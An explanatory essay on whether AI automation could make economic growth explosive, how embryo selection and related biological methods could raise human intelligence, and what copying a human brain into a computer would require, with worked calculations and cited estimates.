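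## Whether faster AI progress would make the whole economy explode

An AI company could double the pace of its research while the rest of the economy carried on as before. Computers are a precedent. According to *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), a desktop machine has about 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s. Yet income per person in the United States has kept growing at the same average rate as it has since 1870, about 2% a year. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), which summarizes the article, suggests that the country may have needed electricity, antibiotics and the internet just to maintain that rate.

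Economists who study the question usually call growth explosive if world output rises by more than 30% a year, roughly ten times the normal rate. At 30%, output doubles in less than three years.

### Growth over the long run

Growth has accelerated before. In 1993, Kremer found that population growth had long risen with population, and he explained this as a feedback loop. More people have more ideas, and everyone can use an idea once somebody has it. In poor societies, better technology mostly allowed more people to survive, and they had still more ideas. Kremer also compared societies that had no contact with one another and found that those with more people at the start later had faster technological change. The feedback loop ended when people in richer countries began having fewer children.

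Hanson described the same history as a series of separate growth modes, each with a steady doubling time. In *Economics of the Singularity* (2008), he estimated that the human economy doubled about every 225,000 years under hunting, every 900 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. Growth became about 250 times faster with the move to farming and 60 times faster with the move to industry. If a third transition sped up growth by a factor in that range, the economy would double every three weeks to three months.

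Two transitions are very little evidence for a third. Their ratios differ by a factor of four, and estimates of output in the distant past are partly guesswork. We also can't infer from the pattern what would cause the next transition, or when it would happen. The pattern is better evidence that growth doesn't have to stay at 2%.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, draw a more cautious lesson from the same record. Growth sped up about thirtyfold after the start of farming before it met one bottleneck, slow population growth. From this, they use a simple statistical rule for rare events to estimate a 40% chance that another bottleneck will appear before growth speeds up another tenfold.

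### If investors could build workers

Savings can buy more machines today, but they cannot buy more people. As each worker gets more equipment, the next machine adds less. If AI and robots could do every job, investors could add workers and equipment together, and twice as much of both should produce about twice as much. Kremer's loop would start again, with machines in place of children. (Brain emulations able to work would have the same effect.)

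Better technology would strengthen the loop. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate by Bloom and colleagues that puts the returns to research for the whole US economy at about 0.32. If a 1% rise in output pays for 1% more machines and 1% more research, output eventually rises by another 1% from the machines and 0.32% from the research. The total of 1.32% is larger than the original rise, so growth accelerates. Shortages of land or energy could reduce the machines' contribution, but growth would still accelerate as long as the machines added more than about 0.68%.

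Cheap enough digital workers would be sufficient for explosive growth even without new technology. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that if people saved a fifth of output, growth would exceed 30% as long as a digital worker cost no more than about $15,000 to build. They estimated that it would have cost about that much in 2023, assuming that an AI system could match a person with 10¹⁵ operations per second. If it needed ten times as many, explosive growth would be unlikely at those prices, although they expected hardware prices to halve about every two and a half years. They left out the cost of robots, which matters a good deal because a single industrial welding system cost around $100,000.

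### When the last tasks set the limit

Automation might instead stop just short of completion. The economist William Baumol observed in 1967 that industries whose productivity rises quickly, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while slow-improving services take up a larger share. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) applied this "cost disease" to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. In one of their examples, machines take over a fixed fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. Almost everything is eventually automated, yet growth stays steady and workers still earn about two-thirds of all income, because the few tasks left to them are essential and hard to improve, and so become expensive.

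Suppose an economy has 100 tasks, each using 1% of its workers and machines, and 90 of the tasks stop needing any. If the tasks must be combined in fixed proportions, this change adds nothing to output by itself, because the other ten tasks still limit it. But if all the freed workers and machines move to those ten tasks, each task gets ten times as many, and output rises tenfold.

The gain is larger if one task can partly replace another. The elasticity of substitution, σ, now measures how easily tasks do so:

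| σ between tasks | Output if freed workers and machines stay idle | Output if they all move to the last ten tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.75 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

The middle column uses the formula 10^(σ/(1−σ)) from Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). The last column uses Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, 10^(1/(1−σ)). Much of the apparent disagreement between optimists and sceptics comes from which σ they choose and whether they assume that workers freed by automation can change occupations, for example from accountant to nurse.

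Every gain in the table is finite and happens once. For growth to average 30% a year, a tenfold gain would have to arrive within about nine years and a hundredfold gain within about eighteen. Afterwards, output would grow only as fast as people got better at the last ten tasks.

The evidence on σ is weak. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a range of 0.45 to 0.87 for the American economy, but those figures measure substitution between capital and labour, not between tasks. Jones and Tonetti assume 0.3 and calculate that if all cognitive work, about a third of the economy, became free, output would rise by only 18%. They assume that nothing else changes, so the displaced workers produce nothing. If those workers could do the remaining work equally well, the gain would be about 78%.

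Jones and Tonetti also simulated the spread of automation through both ordinary production and research. If machines keep improving relative to people as they have across American business since 1950, yearly growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some tasks always need people. This faster simulation starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2%, already well above the actual trend.

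Both simulations rely on shaky historical estimates. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate which tasks industries had automated and when, an approach they call a "heroic measurement". These estimates imply that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people across American business. If automation happened half as fast as ChatGPT reported, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

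Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement to how seriously economists take such bottlenecks. Trammell and the economist Anton Korinek review the economic models in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, revised in 2026. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, the results in an earlier version range from moderate acceleration to infinite output in finite time. The outcome depends on how well machines replace workers, how many tasks they take over and how much they speed up research.

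The range is narrower for the next few years. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by the Anthropic Institute, models the American economy to 2030. In its three scenarios, AI makes output 1.6%, 8.3% or 32% higher than it would otherwise have been. In the most extreme one, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and growth reaches 15% a year, half the threshold for explosive growth. The paper gives no probabilities for the scenarios.

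Faster research raises labour productivity by well under 1% in every scenario, because physical tasks still hold research back. Nearly all the productivity gain comes from AI doing ordinary work. Korinek and colleagues think they probably underestimate research's contribution, because they leave out some of the feedback between research and automation. They also leave out rapid advances in robotics.

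The bottlenecks that delay growth may not delay harm. Jones points out that damage to one essential part of the economy can be very costly, so someone could misuse an AI with superhuman programming skills to attack the financial system long before AI has automated most of the economy.

### Land, laws and robots

Full automation would remove the human bottleneck but leave others. Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine objections to explosive growth and found none decisive. The Earth receives about a thousand times as much energy from sunlight as people use, and built-up areas cover only about 1.5% of habitable land. They estimate that output could therefore grow about a hundredfold even if people never used energy or land more efficiently. At 30% growth a year, output would reach that level in about eighteen years, so physical limits could end explosive growth without preventing it from starting.

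Regulation might prevent explosive economic growth, but governments would have to maintain it for decades while AI became cheaper to train and rivals gained from using it. England banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution, but people smuggled out workers, machines and blueprints anyway, and England repealed the bans in the 1840s. AI may be easier to control at first because training it takes so much computing power.

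Erdil and Besiroglu found slow automation one of the more convincing objections to explosive growth, especially if robots that can do general physical work turn out to be very hard to build. Even a 10,000-fold rise in output, spread over eighty years, would mean growth of only about 12% a year. They considered delays that long implausible, and put the odds of widespread automation and explosive growth by 2100 at about even. They also warned against much confidence in that estimate, because it applies economic models far outside the conditions in which anyone has tested them.

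### Narrow and broad capabilities

Most of these models represent AI capability as one quantity. Cunningham and colleagues divide it into narrow capabilities, which help find better algorithms, and broad capabilities, which raise economic output. The feedback loop in AI research depends only on narrow capabilities, so it could speed up even if a shortage of data held back the broad ones.

Their condition for broad capabilities to accelerate adds a term to the strength of the research loop. Suppose the loop has a strength of 1.2, enough to sustain itself, and each 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency makes broad capabilities 0.3% less responsive to further gains. The added term is then −0.3, which brings the total for broad capabilities to 0.9. Because this total is below 1, broad capabilities do not accelerate on their own, even though AI research does.

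Cunningham and colleagues think AI progress is more likely to accelerate narrowly than broadly in the near term. Narrow acceleration could solve old problems in mathematics and speed up the computational chemistry used to find new materials, while messier work improved slowly. But a system good only at optimizing algorithms might discover an algorithm that learns new jobs from very few examples, and progress would then quickly become broad.

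AI research is also linked to the economy through revenue, because more capable AI earns more money to spend on the chips and data that improve it further. Individual companies already benefit from this loop. Cunningham and colleagues cite figures showing that AI companies' revenue is growing about threefold a year, although outside investors still finance most of the spending. If the loop through the whole economy were strong enough, it could keep AI progress accelerating even if better algorithms alone could not. Its strength depends on how much a gain in capability raises total output, and there is little direct evidence about that.

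### Looking for early signs

Some trends might give early signs of an economic explosion. The economist William Nordhaus looked for them in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), which defines "singularity" as a sharp and continuing acceleration of economic growth. He thought the key question was whether information could replace other inputs. If it can, cheaper computing should eventually bring nearly all income to the owners of capital, and productivity should grow faster and faster.

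Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. According to a forum summary of a later version of his paper, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, productivity growth was slowing and he did not expect a singularity before 2100. A commenter on the same post counted seven tests, of which five failed and two pointed to a singularity more than a century away.

Such tests may give little warning, because the largest gains come when the last bottlenecks disappear. In the earlier example, suppose σ is 0.5, one more task in a hundred becomes free each year, and all the freed workers and machines move to the remaining tasks:

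| Tasks automated | Years taken | Rise in output | Average yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 50% | 50 | 4-fold | 3% |
| 50% to 90% | 40 | 25-fold | 8% |
| 90% to 99% | 9 | 100-fold | 67% |

Halfway through this process, an economist would see nothing unusual. Similarly, in Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, economies that eventually explode look the same for 75 years as those that never do.

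So far, the measured effects of AI on output are small. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed more than 5,000 executives for *Firm Data on AI* (2026). According to Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten reported no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three years. Their productivity forecast works out to a little under half a percentage point a year. Jones and Tonetti cite one lower and one higher estimate for the next decade, Daron Acemoglu's of below 0.1 points a year and Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel's of 0.7.

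Executives know their own firms, but they have no special knowledge of what AI will be able to do in 2029. Output figures also leave out much of the benefit people get from free or cheap chatbots. In Korinek and colleagues' scenarios, almost all the difference between modest and extreme change appears after 2027, so small effects in 2026 are consistent with both. The survey is good evidence that no economic explosion has begun, but much weaker evidence about whether one will happen in the 2030s.

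Financial markets offer another forecast. In *AGI and the EMH* (2023), Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued that people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save and more reason to borrow. If many people expected explosive growth, real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates would rise. Rates would also rise if many people expected AI to kill everyone, since savings would be worthless. In a standard textbook model where people discount the future by 1% a year, annual growth of 2% implies a real interest rate of about 3%, and growth of 30% implies about 31%. Long-term real rates were far below 31% in 2023, so the three concluded that markets did not expect either outcome within the next few decades.

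Interest rates are better evidence than a survey because they combine the judgement of many people with money at stake. But investors may not have considered an event with no precedent, and few of them can afford to bet on it for decades. Rates would also rise much less if investors thought explosive growth unlikely, or expected most of the gains to go to a few people. A rise would not prove that investors had changed their minds about AI, because government borrowing and spending on data centres can also push rates up.

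## How human intelligence could be raised by biological means

People might also start an intelligence explosion by making themselves more intelligent. Embryo selection is the biological method closest to practical use. Companies in the United States already sell it, and its average effect is fairly easy to calculate.

### Choosing among embryos

Embryo selection is an extra step in in vitro fertilization (IVF). A woman takes hormones that make several eggs ripen at once, a doctor collects the eggs, and a laboratory fertilizes them. After five or six days, the laboratory removes a few cells from each surviving embryo and reads their DNA. Software adds up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants to give each embryo a polygenic score, which predicts a trait such as height or IQ. The parents compare the scores and choose an embryo for the doctor to transfer to the womb. The procedure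 doesn't change any DNA, so the parents can choose only from the embryos they have.

Clinics have tested embryos for missing chromosomes and single harmful mutations for over two decades, according to Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper*. Traits that depend on many genes became practical to test for when reading variants from across an embryo's whole genome became affordable.

Three quantities determine the average gain:

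Expected gain = expected best of n draws × spread among siblings × accuracy of the score

The expected best of n draws is how many standard deviations the best of n embryos is expected to lie above the average one. The spread is the standard deviation of the part of IQ that comes from inherited variants, measured among children of the same parents. Accuracy is the correlation between the score and this part of IQ, from 0 for a useless score to 1 for a perfect one.

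Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, used a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points for the inherited differences between siblings. The same number follows from simple assumptions. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points, so its variance is 15 squared, or 225. If inherited variants account for half the variance, their share is about 112. The inherited variance among siblings is about half that of the whole population, or 56, and the square root of 56 is about 7.5.

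The best of ten draws lies 1.54 standard deviations above the average on average, so a perfect score would gain 1.54 × 7.5, or about 11.5 points. Shulman and Bostrom got the same figure by simulating ten million couples, according to the blog Interweave Consulting (2016). With other numbers of embryos and less accurate scores, the formula gives:

| Embryos | Best of n, in standard deviations | Gain with a perfect score | Accuracy of 0.6 | Accuracy of 0.3 |
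|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 8.7 | 5.2 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 | 6.9 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 | 11.3 | 5.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 24.3 | 14.6 | 7.3 |

Extra embryos soon add little to the gain. Choosing from a hundred embryos gives a gain only 63% larger than choosing from ten, while doubling the score's accuracy doubles the gain. The table also assumes that the chosen embryo leads to a birth, which it often does not. If the best of ten does not survive and the parents use the second best, the gain from a perfectly accurate score falls from 11.5 points to about 7.5.

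The scores available in 2019 were far from perfect. Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening human embryos for polygenic traits has limited utility*, estimated an average gain of about 2.5 IQ points, close to the value for five embryos in the table's last column. They also checked height scores against 28 real families. According to Science News' *Why screening DNA for ‘designer babies’ probably won’t work*, the child with the highest score was the tallest in only 7 of them, and was shorter than the family average in 5.

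Even a perfect genetic score might gain less than 11.5 points if it uses only common variants. The pseudonymous writer Gwern estimated in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* that common variants could explain about a third of the variance in the intelligence scores then available. That would make the spread among embryos about 6 points and limit the gain from choosing among ten embryos to about 9 points.

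### What companies claimed in 2026

In September 2026 the start-up Nucleus Genomics announced a score that it said could "optimize" embryos for 14 IQ points. Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) explains that 14.3 points is the expected gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring embryos in a batch of ten. Parents without a score would get an average embryo rather than the lowest-scoring one, so the expected gain is only half the gap. By the company's figures, the gain is about 7 points with ten embryos and 5 with five. The figure for five embryos is about twice the 2019 estimate.

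Those figures fit the formula. Nucleus reports that its score explains about 19% of the variance in cognitive ability between siblings, a correlation of 0.44. Siblings' IQs have a standard deviation of about 10.6 points from all causes, not only genes. Multiplying 1.54, 10.6 and 0.44 gives about 7 points.

The remaining doubt is mainly about the 19%. Nucleus compared the score with the results of a short verbal and numerical reasoning test taken by about 40,000 siblings in the UK Biobank, a large medical database. Short tests are noisy, so the company adjusted its result upwards to estimate how well the score predicts underlying ability. The adjustment is reasonable, since parents care more about ability than one test result, but it depends on knowing how noisy the test is. Nucleus began scoring embryos only in 2025, so nobody can yet compare its predictions with the abilities of the children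 born.

Predictions for a single child would be poor even if the 19% figure is right, because the other 81% of the variance leaves a standard deviation of about 9.5 points around each prediction. The child from the chosen embryo would be more intelligent than a randomly picked sibling about 69% of the time, compared with 50% if the parents chose at random.

A week before the new score came out, the American advertising industry's watchdog recommended that Nucleus stop implying that it can accurately identify the smartest embryo. Nucleus said it would appeal. The watchdog's objection is compatible with a gain of 7 points, because a score can raise the average by several points and still often fail to identify the smartest embryo. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine, the leading professional body for American fertility doctors, had already gone further in December 2025, concluding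 that clinics should not yet use polygenic screening.

Height is easier to predict than intelligence. MeteoWeb's *Selezione genetica degli embrioni per quoziente intellettivo* (2026) reports that the company's height score explains 43% of the variance within families, more than twice the figure for intelligence.

### Why scores work less well between siblings

Researchers usually build a polygenic score from genetic variants that are more common in people who do well on tests or stay longer in education. Some of these variants have no direct effect on the person who carries them. They may be common in a region with good schools, or they may have affected how the person's parents raised them. Such variants help predict which of two strangers will do better, but they don't help in choosing between two siblings, who share the same home and ancestors.

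Emily Merchant of UC Davis points out that a recent score for educational attainment explained about 15% of the variance among unrelated white Americans but only about 5% among siblings. The gain from selection depends on the correlation, which is the square root of the variance explained, so it would be about 42% smaller than the figure for unrelated people implies.

How much predictive power a polygenic score loses when researchers compare siblings also depends on the trait. *Genetic associations between non-cognitive skills and academic achievement over development* reports that a score for cognitive ability lost over a third of its power to predict school achievement, and a score for non-cognitive skills such as motivation lost about half. *Polygenic prediction of occupational status GWAS elucidates genetic and environmental interplay* reports that scores for occupational status lost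 more than half.

Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* argues that companies selling embryo selection need to test their scores on siblings, because their customers always compare embryos from the same family. Nucleus did this, and its 19% figure already accounts for the accuracy lost when comparing siblings.

Its figure does not allow for differences in ancestry, because all the siblings in the test had European ancestry. A polygenic score relies heavily on marker variants, which have no effect themselves but tend to be inherited along with variants that do. A marker that reliably accompanies a useful variant in one population may not do so in another. According to Merchant, the education score explained almost none of the variance among people of colour. Parents without European ancestry can therefore expect a smaller gain from most current scores.

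### Selecting for other traits by accident

Many genetic variants affect more than one trait, so choosing an embryo for intelligence can also change the child's chances of having other traits. Variants linked to high IQ are also somewhat linked to anorexia, according to a press release on the Karavani study from AFHU, which raises money for the Hebrew University.

The genetic variants associated with higher intelligence also overlap slightly with those associated with autism. In *Disorder-Specific Genetic Effects Drive the Associations Between Psychopathology and Cognitive Functioning*, 16-year-olds with a higher polygenic score for autism than their siblings had higher cognitive ability, by about a tenth of a standard deviation for each standard deviation in the autism score. A single round of selecting for intelligence among ten embryos would therefore probably change the risk of autism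 very little, though the effect could build up over repeated rounds.

More reassuringly, *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult ‘polygenic g scores’* found almost no meaningful difference in behaviour problems between people with very high and very low polygenic scores for general ability. But the score predicted verbal ability better than nonverbal ability, so parents who selected on it would partly be selecting for verbal skill.

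Parents who choose embryos for several traits gain less in each. If they give equal weight to two unrelated traits, the expected gain in each falls to about 71% of what they would get by selecting for that trait alone, and with four traits it falls to half. Clinics already choose embryos partly by their appearance under a microscope, because healthy-looking embryos are more likely to lead to a pregnancy, and continuing to do so would also reduce the expected gain in intelligence.

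### Eggs from stem cells

Embryo selection would be much more powerful if parents were not limited to the few eggs a doctor can collect. Scientists are trying to grow eggs from ordinary body cells, a process called in vitro gametogenesis. Katsuhiko Hayashi's team has already done this in mice. In 2016 they turned mouse skin cells into stem cells and then into eggs, which produced healthy, fertile pups.

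Human eggs have been much harder to make. In *The first early human eggs from stem cells* (2026), the Californian company Conception describes turning blood cells into stem cells, and the stem cells into miniature ovaries containing early egg cells. When it announced the result in June 2026, it had not grown the eggs to maturity. Raj (2026) reports in *US startup creates human egg cells from stem cells* that Conception's chief executive, Matt Krisiloff, said much work remained before clinical trials, and told a woman who asked about freezing her eggs that it was probably still a good idea.

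In September 2025, a team at Oregon Health & Science University published a different approach. The researchers replaced the nucleus of a donated egg with one from a skin cell, then made the egg discard half of its chromosomes so that a sperm could fertilize it. Superinteressante's *Cientistas criam óvulos fecundáveis a partir de células da pele humana* reports that they made 82 such eggs. About 9% developed for five or six days after fertilization, and every resulting embryo had chromosome errors. The method might one day help infertile couples, but it would not provide hundreds of eggs, because each one starts as a donated egg.

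### Several generations in a laboratory

The most powerful proposal would use stem-cell eggs to repeat the selection before anyone is born. Carl Shulman described this "iterated embryo selection" in 2009. A laboratory would:

1. choose the highest-scoring embryos from several couples;
2. take stem cells from those embryos and turn them into eggs and sperm;
3. combine these to make a new generation of embryos;
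4. repeat the process, and transfer an embryo to a womb only after the last round.

EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* explains that several generations of selection could then fit into a fraction of the time a person takes to grow up. Repeating the selection would also increase the gains much faster than using larger batches. With a perfect genetic score, choosing the best of ten twice in a row would gain about 23 IQ points, nearly as much as choosing once from a thousand. The laboratory would need embryos from unrelated couples, because crossing close relatives leaves less variation to select from and risks genetic disease.

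The EA Forum article suggests that the method could raise a heritable trait by several standard deviations and might even lead to superintelligence. That would require polygenic scores to predict the trait far outside the range in which researchers have tested them. *Charting the cognitive development of children* found that ability rose steadily with the score from three standard deviations below the average to three above. Choosing the best of ten raises the score by about 1.1 standard deviations each round, so the fourth round would start above that range.

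The variants might also interact in ways that rarely matter in ordinary people, and each round would separate more markers from the variants they are supposed to track. An IQ of 200 or more would have no clear meaning, since IQ measures a person's position relative to other people and there would be almost nobody at that level to compare with.

Nobody can carry out even one round of this in humans yet, because mature eggs from human stem cells do not exist. But there is no obvious biological reason why several rounds should be impossible. In their abstract, included in MIRI's announcement *New Paper* (2013), Shulman and Bostrom expect embryo selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over the following 50 years, and very large effects if stem-cell eggs and sperm become available.

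### Editing genes

Gene editing would let parents give an embryo variants that neither of them has. The newest tools, called base editors, change single letters of DNA without cutting both strands, whereas the earlier CRISPR method cut both. AZoLifeSciences' *Advanced Gene Editing Provides Essential Tool for Studying Early Human Embryonic Development* (2026) describes a test of base editors at Columbia University, published in *Nature* that September. The researchers edited three genes linked to cholesterol and blood disorders in newly fertilized eggs, then followed the embryos for six or seven days. In some experiments, every cell of the embryo had the intended change.

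The editors also sometimes deleted large pieces of chromosomes, though much less often than CRISPR, and made unintended changes that differed from cell to cell within the same embryo. The study's leader, Dieter Egli, concluded that doctors cannot currently edit embryos safely. Smith and Hunt (2026), in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, argue against any use of heritable editing for at least ten years.

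Raising intelligence would be much harder than correcting one disease gene. Suppose that 10,000 variants of equal effect, each found on half of all chromosomes, produce the 7.5-point spread. Each edit would then add only 0.15 IQ points, and matching the 11.5-point gain from a perfect score would take about 77 edits. If each edit independently had a 1% chance of causing serious harm, making 77 edits would seriously harm more than half of the embryos. Some real variants have larger effects, so fewer edits would be needed.

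Gene editing would also require knowing which variants cause differences in intelligence. Embryo selection can use a marker that merely accompanies a useful variant, but changing that marker would do nothing. According to SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos*, Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight, a competitor of Nucleus, thinks editing many genes at once may be "quite a few years away" and expects selection to have most of the practical impact until then.

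### Drugs and implants

Drugs and implants would have the advantage of working on adults. Stimulants such as methylphenidate and modafinil help tired people stay alert, but in healthy, rested adults they have generally produced only small improvements on some tests of attention and memory. No drug is known to raise general intelligence.

Brain–computer interfaces, which read or stimulate brain activity, have mostly helped people with paralysis. Some patients with implants can now move a cursor, type or produce speech by thought. Healthy people can already do these things without an implant, usually faster. Nobody has shown that an implant makes a healthy person more intelligent, and the risks of brain surgery make that hard to test.

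### Why the feedback loop is slow

A child born after embryo selection needs about 20 to 30 years to become a scientist who could improve the methods. AI could go through about a hundred generations in 25 years if each took three months. Human generations also have a minimum length, which rules out singular growth as long as each round of improvement depends on children growing up.

The gain from each generation is modest too. If every child in a country were selected from a batch of ten embryos and gained 7 points, average IQ would rise by 7 points in 25 years. Hanson cited a similar rate for ordinary IQ scores, three points a decade, and that trend has not caused an explosion. However, raising the average by 7 points would make people with an IQ above 145 about four times as common, and they may contribute a large share of new ideas in genetics.

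But there is a limit to how much even brilliant geneticists could improve ordinary embryo selection. With a perfect genetic score for intelligence, choosing among ten embryos would gain 11.5 IQ points. Any further gain would require more embryos or another method, such as editing or repeated selection.

Repeated selection in the laboratory would increase the gain from each cycle of enhancement, but would not make the cycle much shorter. If each round of selection took a year and gained 7 points, five rounds would gain 35 points in five years, but the resulting child would need another 25 years to become a researcher. Ordinary scientists or AI could keep improving the methods during that time, but enhanced minds would not be causing that progress.

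## How a brain could be copied into a computer

A whole-brain emulation of an experienced scientist would start with that scientist's knowledge and skills, so no one would have to wait for a child to grow up.

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, distinguish a simulation, which only has to give the same outputs as the original, from an emulation, which has to produce them by the same internal steps. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, it would probably make one up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it had none.

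Engineers might not have to understand intelligence to copy it, but Sandberg and Bostrom concede that engineers would need to understand the brain at least well enough to know which details to record.

Copying a brain into a computer would involve scanning it, reconstructing its wiring from the images, and running a model of the result. In 1986 biologists finished the first connectome (a map of a nervous system's wiring), for a roundworm with 302 neurons. A complete map of an adult fruit fly's brain followed in 2024, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses (the junctions where one neuron signals to another). In 2025 a consortium called MICrONS published a map of one cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, about 0.2% of the mouse's brain. The human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons.

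### Scanning

Every method that can show single synapses across a whole brain requires the brain to be dead. Technicians fill the tissue with chemicals that preserve its structure. For electron microscopy, the usual method, they then stain it with heavy metals, cut it into sections a few tens of nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) thick and photograph each one. The sections must be this thin because the narrowest axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's output, are about 50 nanometres wide.

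The amount of data grows with the volume of the brain. Suppose a microscope records the tissue as cubes 10 nanometres across, at two bytes per cube. One cubic millimetre contains 10¹⁵ cubes, which fill 2,000 terabytes. The fastest current microscopes split their beam into 91 parts and can sustain about 200 million cubes a second. With brain volumes from Zanichelli and colleagues, that gives:

| | Fruit fly | Mouse | Human |
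|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 140,000 | 70 million | 86 billion |
| Brain volume (mm³) | 0.04 | 500 | 1,200,000 |
| Raw images (terabytes) | 80 | 1 million | 2.4 billion |
| Time on one microscope | 2.3 days | 79 years | 190,000 years |

Twenty of these microscopes could therefore scan a mouse brain in about four years, but scanning a human brain in the same time would take nearly 50,000. Uncompressed, the images of a human brain would fill about 15% of the world's estimated digital storage in 2025. Storage is the easier problem, because one compression method shrinks such images 128-fold without harming the later tracing. That would reduce the total for a human brain to about 19 million terabytes, which a few large data centres could hold.

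Expansion microscopy might make scanning cheaper. Ordinary light microscopes blur together anything less than about 250 nanometres apart, so researchers soak the tissue in a gel that swells in water and pulls its contents apart evenly. In 2025 one team expanded mouse cortex about 16-fold and imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in 6.5 hours on a standard microscope. At that rate one microscope would need about 370 years to scan a mouse brain, which is still slower than the best electron microscopes. But those can cost up to $10 million each, and faster light microscopes could match their speed. Expansion also lets researchers label particular proteins, most of which electron microscopy cannot show.

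### Reconstruction

Software has to line up the images and follow each neuron from one to the next. The biologist Gerry Rubin, quoted in IBTimes Australia's *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain*, recalls that the worm team bought a giant computer for this in the early 1970s. After about two years they realized it was far too weak, so they traced the neurons by hand on photographic prints with coloured markers, and the whole project took 15 years.

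AI now does most of the tracing. In September 2026 Google and the Janelia Research Campus published a map of about 166,000 neurons in a male fly's brain and nerve cord, which Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls the largest brain map to date. One AI model filled in the seams between blocks of tissue, and another traced the neurons through the tissue.

An axon one millimetre long crosses 50,000 images taken 20 nanometres apart, and if the tracing software loses it in one of them, every synapse beyond that point can't be matched to its neuron. The software may also merge two neurons into one. People have to find and correct these mistakes, which took 33 person-years for the 2024 fly map, or about half an hour per neuron. Mammalian neurons take much longer. Correcting the local branches of a single pyramidal cell, a common type in mouse cortex with long, fine axons, takes about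 40 hours. The MICrONS cube contains some 120,000 neurons and half a billion synapses, but by January 2025 people had corrected the axons of only about 1,700 neurons.

Most of the expected cost of mapping a mammal's connectome has therefore been human labour. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, for a whole mouse brain. Imaging would cost $200–300 million and proofreading another $7–21 billion, or $100–300 per neuron. At the same price per neuron, proofreading a human brain would cost $9–26 trillion.

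Those estimates are already out of date. In 2025 Google researchers introduced PATHFINDER, an AI system that sped up proofreading 84-fold on high-quality images. If it worked equally well on a whole mouse brain, proofreading would cost $83–250 million, about the same as imaging. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects a total cost of about $1 per neuron by 2030, compared with about $16,000 per neuron for the worm. At that rate, a human connectome would cost around $86 billion. But this projection is a long extrapolation, because no one has mapped a brain even a hundredth the size of a mouse's.

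Another approach is to label each neuron so that it can be recognized on both sides of a gap in the images. The research organization E11 Bio uses viruses to make each neuron produce its own random combination of 18 proteins. If software loses an axon, it can look for the same combination further on. In a small piece of mouse brain, this made automatic tracing eight times as accurate. The viruses have to reach the neurons while the animal is alive, so a person would need the treatment before death. The best viruses that can be injected into the bloodstream reach only 5–20% of brain cells.

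### Choosing a level of detail

A model could represent a brain as a few dozen connected regions or as a collection of individual molecules. Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels of detail. Most of the experts at a workshop they held in 2007 expected emulation to need something between levels 4 and 6. Each level includes everything in the ones before it, and the computing requirement rises steeply:

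| Level | What the model adds | Calculations per second for a human brain |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Spiking network | When each neuron fires and the state of its synapses | 10¹⁸ |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Voltages, currents and ion channels in each part of a neuron | 10²² |
| 6. Metabolome | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules | 10²⁵ |
| 10. Single molecules | The position of every molecule | 10⁴³ |

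The largest supercomputers of 2026 can perform about 10¹⁸ calculations a second, so level 4 may already be within reach, but level 6 needs ten million times as much. More recent estimates for simple models are lower. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse neuron as a single point or as five compartments takes 0.3 to 4 million calculations a second and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. At that rate, a human brain's 86 billion neurons would need between 3 × 10¹⁶ and 3 × 10¹⁷ calculations a second and about 2,000 terabytes of memory.

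Emulating a brain at any level above the molecular one relies on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that small-scale details affect larger-scale behaviour only through their overall result. Computers have this property, so a programmer can emulate an old games console without modelling the electrons in its circuits. Turbulent water lacks it, because the smallest eddies can change the whole flow. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole-brain emulation would be infeasible if brains also lacked scale separation.

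An emulation doesn't have to match its original moment by moment. Even a network of three neurons can behave chaotically, so that tiny differences grow until two runs look nothing alike. Real brains are noisy, and Sandberg and Bostrom would accept a model whose errors are smaller than that noise.

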